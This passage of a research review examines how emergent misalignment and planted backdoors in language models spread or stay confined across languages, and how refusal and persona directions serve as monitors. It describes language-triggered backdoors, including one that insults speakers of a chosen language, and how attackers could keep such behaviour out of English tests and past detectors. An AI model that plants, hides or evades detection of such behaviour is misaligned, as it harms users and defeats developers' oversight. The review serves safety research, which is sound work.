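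A shared direction could result from using a very small adapter. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, in one layer of the open model Qwen2.5-14B caused misaligned answers 9.5% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Like a single training step on a linear layer, such an adapter moves the layer's output along the same line in every language, and the language affects only how far. If the Tiny Aya researchers used an adapter this small, a shared direction was almost guaranteed, and the interesting finding is how the overlap varies between languages.

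Even that finding depends on when they measured the overlap. If they measured it after fine-tuning, the overlap could reflect the harmful answers instead of explaining them, as with BLOOM's hidden states.

The scoring could also make transfer look weaker in languages the model handles badly. Suppose 20% of the model's coherent answers are misaligned in both Portuguese and Yoruba, but only half of its Yoruba answers are coherent. If the incoherent answers stay in the total, the reported Yoruba rate drops to 10% only because the model is worse at Yoruba.

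Tiny Aya sometimes gives answers that are hard to classify. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, volunteers gave it harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. About 30% of the untuned model's responses were neither refusals nor compliance, because it answered in the wrong language, translated the request or produced nonsense. This share was 44% to 45% in models fine-tuned in English. The untuned model would have scored 96% safe on a simple safe-or-unsafe measure, although it refused only 66% of the requests. Mixed-language requests are probably harder to follow than a plain question in Yoruba, so hard-to-classify answers may be less common in the misalignment test.

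The full rates should help show whether script matters, because Hindi and Marathi share a script, while Hindi and Urdu have very similar everyday grammar and vocabulary but different scripts. If the Hindi rate is close to the Urdu rate and far from the Marathi rate, script probably matters little.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model already represents different kinds of speaker, and that training on bad answers makes it behave more like a harmful one. This would explain why the subject of the training data matters little. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about any one of health, law, personal finance or car maintenance made it broadly misaligned.

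Nadaf looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in hidden states came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four main directions from many such differences in each of four subject areas, including code. The subspaces spanned by these directions had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

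Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared persona subspace from its hidden states:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. If the subspace were the single direction (1, 0) and a hidden state were (3, 2), the result would be (0, 2). The model can't use the part of the hidden state along the persona directions, but it can still use the rest.

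| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice) | 27.7% | |
| Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Adding the subspace to the untuned model | up to 45.4% | none |

These results come from one model, but they are stronger evidence than a correlation because Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance and changed the model's behaviour in both directions. However, removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and its score for following the training data fell from 0.90 to 0. The intervention may have removed the ability to portray any bad character, rather than something specific to broad misalignment. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, cut misalignment by about a third, so other parts of the model's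 activity probably contribute once the behaviour has formed.

Nadaf compared subjects rather than languages, so applying the result to languages is an inference. If the model uses the same persona directions when it answers in Hindi, and English training shifts them whatever the language, its Hindi answers should become misaligned too. But the model might represent a reckless Hindi speaker differently from a reckless English one, which researchers can check by comparing persona vectors across languages. It might also learn to be reckless only in English.

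*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives some reason to doubt the second possibility. It reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the subject of its training data, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. If the same holds for languages, a model trained on harmful English answers would tend to become harmful in general. However, the study compared general and narrow misbehaviour, not languages.

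### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed models to be evil, they found no consistent relationship, so they argue that fine-tuning does more than switch on a general evil persona.

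The correlation overstates the relationship for individual prompts, because the researchers calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each model. Still, it suggests that emergent misalignment weakens gradually as questions become less like the training data. Under this account, transfer between languages would also be uneven, so the Tiny Aya result doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

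If a model represents a language very differently from English but uses the same persona directions in both, the persona account predicts strong transfer to that language and the distance account predicts weak transfer. A researcher could look for such a language by measuring, in the untuned model, how far each language's representations are from those of English and how closely its persona directions match.

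Distance may not predict harmfulness well across translations, though. When Li, Dai and colleagues paraphrased questions, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero in two models and only −0.23 in a third. Distance predicted harmfulness for questions with different meanings but mostly failed when only the wording changed. Translation also keeps the meaning, and it changes the wording much more than paraphrasing does. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores did somewhat better on paraphrases, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.42, and might be a better starting point for predicting differences between languages.

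The same study found that misalignment directions depend on the training data. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity of 0.77), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. A direction shared between languages after fine-tuning on one English dataset may therefore not be shared after fine-tuning on another.

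*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) gives more reason to expect broad transfer. Misalignment stayed high when the subject changed but dropped sharply when the task changed, for example from tutoring to critique. A translated question keeps the same subject and task, so only the change of language could weaken the effect.

### Could the trained language become a cue?

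Emergent misalignment can appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the same questions came with an instruction to fill in a code template and answer as a Python string. Most of the questions had nothing to do with programming.

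The topic of a question can also be a cue. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

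Further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations made the insecure-code model look safe on the standard questions and lowered its rate of misaligned answers under the coding cue to 0.41%. Mixing in good data from the start was much less effective at removing the hidden behaviour. One of the original controls was also more misaligned than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar purpose.

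In principle, a language could work like the fish. Whether it does should depend on how well language separates the bad answers from the good ones in the training data. Here are four invented datasets, each with 1,000 bad answers in Portuguese:

| Good answers added | Share of Portuguese answers that are bad | Share of other answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | no data |
| 4,000 in Portuguese | 20% | no data |
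| 4,000 in other languages | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 in Portuguese, 2,000 in other languages | 33% | 0% |

The first dataset contains no evidence that other languages are different. The test of Tiny Aya seems to have used this kind of dataset, with English in place of Portuguese. In the second dataset, the model can't use language to tell good from bad, so it would have to rely on something else. In the experiment with insecure code and conversations, which was of this second kind, the cue was the code format.

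In the third dataset, language perfectly predicts whether an answer is good or bad. A company that buys training data from a different supplier in each country could end up with a similar dataset if one supplier's answers are bad. The model might then seem aligned in every language except Portuguese, and a test in English would miss the problem. In the fourth dataset, language only partly predicts whether an answer is bad, and the model might combine it with the subject or the format.

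Dubiński and colleagues did not use a language as a cue in their main experiments, and there seems to be no published test of emergent misalignment with the third dataset. The closest is *Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect*, a small preliminary study posted on the forum LessWrong, which trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 7,000 medical questions. Half were in African American English with harmful answers, and half were in Standard American English with good ones. After training, the model's answers were clearly less aligned when the standard test questions were in African American English.

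The cue was imperfect, because three of the questions still produced misaligned answers when asked in Standard American English. All the training answers were in Standard American English, so the cue was the way the user wrote, not the language of the reply. If a model can detect a difference this small, it should also detect the difference between Portuguese and English, which affects almost every word.

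The same author tested a model that had learned bad medical advice only from Standard American English, as in the first dataset in the table. Its answers to most questions were better aligned in African American English, although the untuned model had treated the two dialects almost identically. This suggests that misalignment may weaken in an unfamiliar variety of a language even when nothing in the data marks that variety as safe. The evidence is weak, because each question had only ten answers and two questions didn't fit the pattern.

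O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used a second language in training, but not to test whether misalignment spreads to unseen languages. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model on five versions of risky advice. These were the original data, versions in capital letters, Shakespearean English and verse, and one that paired English questions with German answers. Misalignment averaged 41% across the five versions on tests outside the subject of the training data, but this average doesn't show how German compares with the others.

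The fine-tuned models also answered new questions in the style of their training answers. The German version does not test a new language, because German was in the training data. The experiment does show that a model can keep the style and lose some of the harm. The researchers first taught the model that harmful behaviour belongs to a special context, marked by an invented word, and then trained it on the risky advice in that context. Without the word, misalignment fell to 17%, while the styles still carried over to some degree. Prompts that resembled the special context brought some of the misalignment back. Researchers could test whether German acts as a similar cue by asking the German-trained model to answer in English and checking whether it becomes less harmful.

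### Sensitivity to surface features

Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as these experiments suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

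Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated themselves, not in the data of the earlier studies. That seems right. The experiment undermines the idea that a little safe data gives lasting protection, but it doesn't explain away the original misalignment, and Rao and colleagues accept that the effect exists.

Other work supports their broader point that surface features matter. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The original contrast between insecure code and its educational version also doesn't always replicate. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

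This is a problem for research on languages because translation changes many surface features at once, most obviously length. The comparison by Salamanca and colleagues shows that tokenizers use more tokens for the same amount of text in some scripts than in others. Suppose someone trains one model on English advice and another on a Khmer translation, and the Khmer model turns out less misaligned. The reason could be the language, or that the Khmer answers were twice as long in tokens. Matching the number of tokens would mean cutting or rewriting the Khmer answers, which changes their content.

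Translation can also change how obviously wrong the advice is. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A poor translation could make a subtle error obvious or remove it, so bilingual readers would need to check that the translated advice is still harmful in the same way.

In a study that trains only in English, these problems affect only the test questions, but they may still be severe. Li, Dai and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 different ways. Harmfulness scores for the same question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. If meaningless additions have such a large effect, a single Hausa translation of each question can't give a reliable rate for Hausa. Researchers would need several independent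 translations of every question and several English paraphrases for comparison. A difference between English and Hausa would be good evidence about language only if it were clearly larger than the differences among the English paraphrases.

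## Behaviours trained to appear in only one language

An attacker may want a hidden behaviour to appear in only one language. For example, they might want a model to insult people who write in German but answer everyone else normally, including a developer who tests it in English. The language is then the trigger, and any spread to other languages is a failure of the attack. Two research teams have built backdoors triggered by a language or a mixture of languages. Both backdoors usually activated when triggered, but the evidence that they stay inactive otherwise is much weaker.

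### One language as the trigger

In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models mostly on ordinary English examples, but about 5% of the examples were in the language chosen as the trigger and had bad answers. When the models classified film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic, the backdoor worked on 96% to 99.9% of inputs in each of seven trigger languages, including Arabic and Korean. Accuracy in English stayed within about one percentage point of that of a model trained on clean data.

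The researchers also fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions, with German, French or Italian as the trigger. The bad answer was either a sentence insulting the intelligence of that language's speakers or a fixed choice of option A. The ranges below, in per cent, cover all the models, trigger languages and bad answers:

| Question set | Success in the trigger language | False activation in English |
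|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 85.1–98.8 | 0–1.8, and 40.5 in one run |
| SIQA (social situations) | 74.4–99.1 | 0–0.5 |
| ARC-e (school science) | 25.5–96.7 | 0–0.4 |

Wang and colleagues describe false activation as basically zero in all settings and don't discuss the run where it was 40.5%. Their formula seems to count English questions that the model answered in another language, regardless of the answer's content. In that run, the model still chose the right option on 54.6% of English questions, compared with 59.2% for the clean model. If every answer counted as a false activation had been an insult with no option chosen, the model would have needed to get 92% of the remaining questions right to reach that score, so many of those answers were probably correct answers in German.

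The researchers measured false activation only in English, which is the bigger gap. The training data contained English and one other language, so a model trained on German insults could have learned to insult anyone who writes in German or anyone who doesn't write in English. Both rules would produce the same figures in the table. To establish their claim that the attack precisely targets one group of speakers, the researchers would need to test the German backdoor in other languages, such as Dutch or French.

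The backdoor also depended on the kind of question. When Llama's chat version was trained on CommonsenseQA with French as the trigger, the attack worked on 96.6% of French questions from that set, but on only 13.3% of those from SIQA and 8.4% of those from a set of yes-or-no questions.

To make the backdoor work on any task, Wang and colleagues trained three chat models on general conversation in the trigger language, then on harder examples designed to broaden the backdoor. The backdoor's average success rate across six question sets ranged from 16% (Qwen with German) to 89% (DeepSeek with French). Average English accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points, although this training included no ordinary English examples. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often this version activated falsely.

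### A mixture of languages as the trigger

In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a trigger meant to make a model misbehave only when successive parts of a text are in Chinese, English and German, in that order. Llama-3-8B and two Qwen2 models, with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, each learned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, and answer questions about a passage.

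The attack worked on every test input in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on question answering, where it worked on 91% and 92.5% of inputs. On Llama, it still worked every time when a different translation system produced the text, so it didn't depend on the exact wording.

To test for false activation, Zheng and colleagues altered the mix of languages in Llama's test inputs. Success fell to 0% on all three tasks, both when they replaced one language with another and when they disrupted the structure by removing one language and swapping two. This is a better test than the one in *BadLingual*, because it includes inputs that closely resemble the trigger. All the rates in the paper are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test inputs per task. Zero activations in 200 inputs are compatible with a true rate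 of up to about 1.5%. The paper doesn't specify which language was substituted, so it is unclear whether a close relative of German would also have failed to set off the backdoor.

One attempted defence translated mixed-language texts into a single language, both before training and during use, but the attack still worked 33% to 36% of the time. The researchers suspect that models can also learn to treat the wording of machine translations as a trigger. This could also have affected the question-answering results in *BadLingual*, because a translation system produced the trigger-language examples from English ones. Testing the backdoor on text by native German writers, and on machine translations into a third language, would show how much it depends on German itself.

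### Sharing meaning while keeping track of language

These results need not conflict with the evidence that models represent the same meaning similarly in different languages, because a model must also identify which language it is reading, if only to answer in the right one. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, looked for this information in Llama-3.2-1B using 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the early, middle and late layers they report in detail, the representations of at least 98% of sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the averages for the other two.

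They also trained a simple classifier to identify about 200 languages from the model's internal activity. Its average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification, was between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, found similar results in six larger models with five languages. Averaged over each model's layers, a linear classifier identified the language correctly 85.5% to 96.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

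Such classifiers may partly detect script, tokenization or subject matter instead of language, a common concern that *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) discusses. A backdoor could still work this way, because it can use any feature that reliably accompanies the trigger language. But the feature it uses should affect where it activates by mistake. Martins and Dunn's classifier scored only about 0.76 on Hindi because it confused Hindi with other languages in the Devanagari script, so a backdoor meant for Hindi might also activate in Marathi, which uses the same script.

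The single-layer derivation used earlier can show how hidden states can be similar across languages and still identify the language. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a meaning part of length 3 and a language part of length 1, and all these parts are perpendicular. The hidden states for the same request in French and Spanish then have a dot product of 9 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, but the language part still distinguishes them perfectly.

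Training on the French request with a bad answer moves the model towards that answer by 10 units in French and 9 in Spanish. Now suppose that training on the Spanish request with an ordinary answer pushes equally hard in the opposite direction. The combined change to the matrix is:

ΔW = −η g (h_French − h_Spanish)ᵀ

The meaning parts cancel, so only the difference between the languages remains:

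| Tested language | Bad French answers only | Bad French and ordinary Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|
| French | 10 | 1 |
| Spanish | 9 | −1 |
| Thai | 9 | 0 |

The behaviour now needs ten times as much training to become equally strong in French, but it no longer spreads to Spanish or Thai. In real training, the French and Spanish examples would rarely have equal effects. The Spanish examples would have little effect while the model answered them normally, and more once the French training began to change those answers. Thai is unaffected only because its language part differs equally from those of French and Spanish. A language that the model represents as more like French than Spanish could still pick up some of the behaviour.

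### What contrasting examples teach

With a language as the trigger, every ordinary example in another language is a contrasting example. With a sentence as the trigger, ordinary examples in other languages don't provide this contrast unless they contain the sentence. Take the invented backdoor that makes a model refuse French requests ending with "Il pleut à Lyon":

| Request | Trigger sentence | Answer in the training data |
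|---|---|---|
| French | Present | Refusal |
| French | Absent | Ordinary |
| Spanish | Absent | Ordinary |
| Spanish | Present, in Spanish | Ordinary |

Without the last row, the training data fits both a rule that the trigger works in any language and a rule that it works only in French. Beniwal and colleagues' experiments with "cf" have the same ambiguity. Spanish requests that contain the trigger but get an ordinary answer resolve it, because they contradict the first rule. Spanish requests without the trigger don't help, since they get an ordinary answer under both rules.

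There seems to be no published test of this inference with languages, but Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested something similar with English words. They wanted LLaMA-7B to give the wrong emotion for a message only when one chosen word was in the instruction and another was in the message. Here is how often the backdoor activated, in per cent, with and without contrasting examples that contained just one of the words in its usual place:

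| Words in the test input | No contrasting examples | With contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both, in the intended places | 100 | 99.97 |
| Only the instruction word | 1.86 | 2.37 |
| Only the message word | 99.96 | 2.61 |
| Both, in the instruction | 95.22 | 44.25 |
| Both, in the message | 100 | 22.62 |

Without contrasting examples, the model learned to react to the message word and mostly ignore the instruction word. Contrasting examples corrected this, but the backdoor still activated fairly often when both words were in the same place, which the examples didn't cover. Huang and colleagues reduced false activation to about 2% in one setting by covering more arrangements. By analogy, training on ordinary answers to Spanish requests that contain the trigger might keep a backdoor out of Spanish but not out of Thai.

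Dubiński and colleagues' recipes fit the same pattern, because contrast with harmless recipes kept misalignment out of answers to ordinary questions. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, also used near misses to build backdoors. One makes a model quote Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Near misses still produced slightly unusual internal activity in that model, so a model's internal activity may separate triggers from near misses less sharply than its answers do.

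However, a behaviour can stay narrow without contrasting examples. In *CL-Attack*, the ordinary examples for rating prediction and question answering included Chinese, English and German texts, because the researchers worried that these would otherwise set off the backdoor. The ordinary film reviews were all in English, so the model could have learned a simpler rule, such as reacting to any text that contains Chinese. Yet altered mixtures never set off the film-review backdoor either.

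The chat version of *BadLingual* is another apparent exception. DeepSeek's French backdoor worked 89% of the time in French, while its English accuracy stayed at the clean model's level. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because languages share few tokens, but backdoors have spread between languages with different scripts. Another possible reason is that the insult the model was trained to produce was a French sentence, and chat models usually answer English questions in English. The behaviour might have spread further if it had been something the model could easily express in any language, such as refusing.

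Contrasting examples are therefore probably not necessary to keep a behaviour in one language, but they should do so more reliably. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of one model on the invented dataset, with and without the Spanish requests that contain the trigger, while keeping the total amount of Spanish data the same. Testing the copies in Spanish, Portuguese and Thai would show whether the behaviour also stays out of languages that had no contrasting examples.

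### When the only test is in English

How much a clean result in English reveals about Portuguese, say, depends on how the behaviour would have got there. Let p be the probability, before any testing, that a model has a certain bad behaviour in Portuguese. Let d be the probability that an English test would detect it if so. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is:

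p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. If the behaviour would usually spread to English, so that d is 80%, a clean English test lowers the probability to 2.2%. If someone has deliberately confined the behaviour to Portuguese, so that d is only 2%, the probability falls only to 9.8%, however many English questions the test contained.

An attacker has good reason to make d small. Wang and colleagues point out that English would be a poor trigger for an attack on one group, because so many people speak it as a second language. English is also an obvious language for a developer to test, and an attacker can include ordinary English answers in the training data to keep the behaviour out of English.

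An English test should be more informative when a behaviour arises by accident, because nobody chose the language it appears in. When Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers, refusals weakened in every language they tested, whichever language they trained in. But training data can also differ between languages by accident, as when only a company's Portuguese supplier provides bad answers. Even harmless fine-tuning can affect languages unevenly, as it did in the Llama model that Hawkins and colleagues tuned in Hindi.

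## Whether shared representations make hidden behaviours easier to detect

A developer who can't test a model's answers in every language could look at its internal activity instead. If a hidden behaviour uses the same direction in the hidden states in every language, a detector built from English examples should also work in Thai or Hausa. If the behaviour works through a different internal mechanism in some languages, or an unusual one in all of them, the detector will miss it and leave the developer falsely assured. The best evidence for a shared direction comes from refusals, and the best evidence for an unusual mechanism comes from a planted phrase that makes a model switch languages.

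### Computing a refusal direction

Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the hidden state x at one layer, at a token near the end of each prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean of x over harmful requests) − (mean of x over harmless requests)

Suppose the harmful average is (4, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2). Their difference, r, is (3, 0), which becomes r̂ = (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new hidden state's score is its dot product with r̂. A request with the hidden state (3.5, 7) scores 3.5, so a detector with its threshold at 2.5, halfway between the two averages' scores, would flag it.

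Removing the direction r from every hidden state, by the same subtraction Nadaf used for the persona subspace, should make the model refuse less, and adding a multiple of r should make it refuse more. These interventions test whether the model actually uses the direction. Good scores alone don't prove that it does, because the two sets may also differ in style or subject.

### One direction in fourteen languages

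In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed refusal directions from translations of the same English requests, 128 harmful and 128 harmless per language. They tried every layer and several token positions and kept the direction whose removal most reduced the model's tendency to begin its answer with a word like "Sorry".

Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in all 14 languages, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Removing them raised compliance to nearly 90% or higher in every language where the models had reliably refused. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

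These models' refusals therefore depend on nearly the same direction in many languages, which fits the evidence that languages share some of the weights behind refusals. This direction could help detect a hidden refusal, such as the one set off by "Il pleut à Lyon". If a harmless request in Thai produced a high refusal score, a monitor could flag the problem without knowing the trigger. But Wang and colleagues studied models with no planted behaviour, so this use of the direction is untested.

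Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. The directions therefore show only that refusals look alike across languages when they happen. A detector of harmful requests also has to catch those that the model answers, which lay between the harmful and harmless groups in their plots.

The two groups were also less distinct outside English. The silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.50 for English in Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.22 and 0.32 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. Wang and colleagues attribute failed refusals to this weaker separation. However, the score is a poor predictor of where refusals fail. Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), but the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5%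 in German.

### A shifted score or a missing one

An English detector can fail in another language for two reasons that need different remedies. Here are invented average scores in three languages, with a threshold of 5 chosen in English:

| Language | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 9 | Nothing |
| Language A | −2 | 4 | A lower threshold |
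| Language B | 2 | 2 | A different direction |

In language A, harmful requests get lower scores, as Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages. A few labelled examples would be enough to find a better threshold. In language B, no threshold works. Researchers disagree about whether low-resource languages are like A or B.

Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*. The model already complied with most harmful requests in two of them, Bashkir and Tajik. Here are compliance rates in per cent before and after removing each direction:

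| Language of the direction | Own language, before | Own language, after | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | near 100 | near 100 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 90–97 | 93 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 72 | 6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 92 | 33 |

The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one. The Bashkir and Tajik directions failed even in their own languages, probably because the model rarely refuses in those languages and so provides few refusals to learn from. In both languages, removing the English direction still eliminated nearly all the remaining refusals, and adding it cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. This suggests that the English direction is a better starting point than the Bashkir one for monitoring refusals in Bashkir.

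Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are much more pessimistic. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests in four African languages and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

A share of 100% means that harmful and harmless requests differ along the English direction by as much as they do in English. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means that harmful requests score lower than harmless ones. These are the results at layer 16, in per cent, for directly translated requests:

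| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve shares are below 10%. Native speakers also rewrote the requests to suit local culture, but this hardly changed each language's average direction, so culturally unfamiliar wording can't be the main cause.

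The retained share depends on both the length and the direction of the difference. For Swahili in Llama, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.46, and the retained share is lower than 0.46 only because the Swahili difference is about 59% as long as the English one. In the other eleven cases, the cosine similarity is close to zero or negative, so most of these results resemble language B in the invented table.

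Aziz and colleagues found the opposite in some of the same languages and in the same or closely related models. They computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one. Harmful requests scored higher over 85% of the time in most of the 23 languages tested, and far more often than the 50% expected by chance even in the weakest low-resource case. The languages included Swahili and Amharic, and the models included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A negative retained share means that harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average, so the two sets of results can hardly both describe the same kind of request.

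Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which may average out features peculiar to English. They also chose the layer where removing the direction most reduced refusals. In Llama this was layer 10, well before the layer 16 that Oppong and colleagues report, but in Qwen it was layer 15, so the choice of layer can't explain everything. The studies also used different requests. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from separate collections, so their direction may partly separate the two by style or subject. Oppong and colleagues add that their models split Amharic into many small fragments, which may distort the hidden states before any judgement about harm. Testing both directions on both sets of requests would probably resolve the conflict.

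If Aziz and colleagues are right, a small amount of data in the target language should fix the detector, and their results mostly support this. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in that language often improved classification. They also built a monitor that classifies requests and pushes the model towards refusing the harmful ones. In Llama, a version calibrated only on high-resource languages made things worse. Across six low-resource languages, the average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points. With 32 examples of each kind from the target language, the gap grew to 41.5 points.

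The calibration examples can sometimes come from a different language. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked about as well on the others (an F1 score of 0.908, against 0.912 on its own language). In Llama, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* also supports Aziz and colleagues' view. It reports that the refusal mechanism is present but inactive for requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, and uses the English refusal direction to restore it.

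### Persona directions

Refusal directions are of limited use against emergent misalignment, because the misaligned models often still refuse harmful requests. A direction for the model's character should be more useful. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes such directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The "evil" vector becomes active before the model gives an evil response, so a monitor could flag the response before it appears. *Persona vectors* also reports that changes in character after fine-tuning correlate strongly with shifts along these vectors. These findings don't establish whether vectors computed in English work as well in other languages.

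The most detailed evidence concerns a related direction, the assistant axis, which separates a model's normal helpful character from the characters it plays when told to. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed this axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. They took the model's average activity over ordinary answers and subtracted its average activity while playing 30 different roles.

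The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.74. It was generally higher for languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.77). Chinese was an exception, at only 0.62.

Random error explains little of the difference. Two independent runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the errors are independent, one can correct for them by dividing by the square root of the product of these two figures:

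0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

The corrected similarity is still low. Translation is harder to rule out as a cause, because a model translated all the prompts and no person checked them.

A threshold chosen in English transferred even worse than the direction. An earlier method keeps models in character by raising any score on the assistant axis that falls below a fixed threshold. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's average score during ordinary answers was above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. Using that threshold to detect changes of character would therefore cause frequent false alarms outside English, especially in low-resource languages.

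Steering with the English axis worked better than these comparisons suggest. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, with instructions to play an unscrupulous character. Pushing the model away from its normal character along each language's own axis made it give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing it along the English axis. *PRISM* (2026), a study of three models that can operate other software, gives another reason not to rely on cosine similarity alone. Ministral had the most similar directions across languages but the smallest steering effects, though partly because the researchers could apply only a weak push to it. When the steering direction came from another language, Qwen kept the full effect and Llama kept about half.

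Yoo and colleagues also cite Kim and Kang (2026), who report that "evil" persona vectors transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages. This agrees with the experiments on Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. It favours an English detector over one built in a language the model handles badly, but it doesn't show that the English threshold would be right for other languages.

An English detector is less sensitive in other languages, even when it doesn't raise false alarms. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model 4 units away from its normal character along the assistant axis for the language in use. If nothing else changes, the shift along the English axis is 4 times the cosine similarity between the two axes, or about 3.6 units for Spanish and 1.5 for Swahili. A developer could correct for different starting points by comparing the tuned model with the original in the same language,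 but the measured shift would still be smaller.

### A planted trigger in Gaperon

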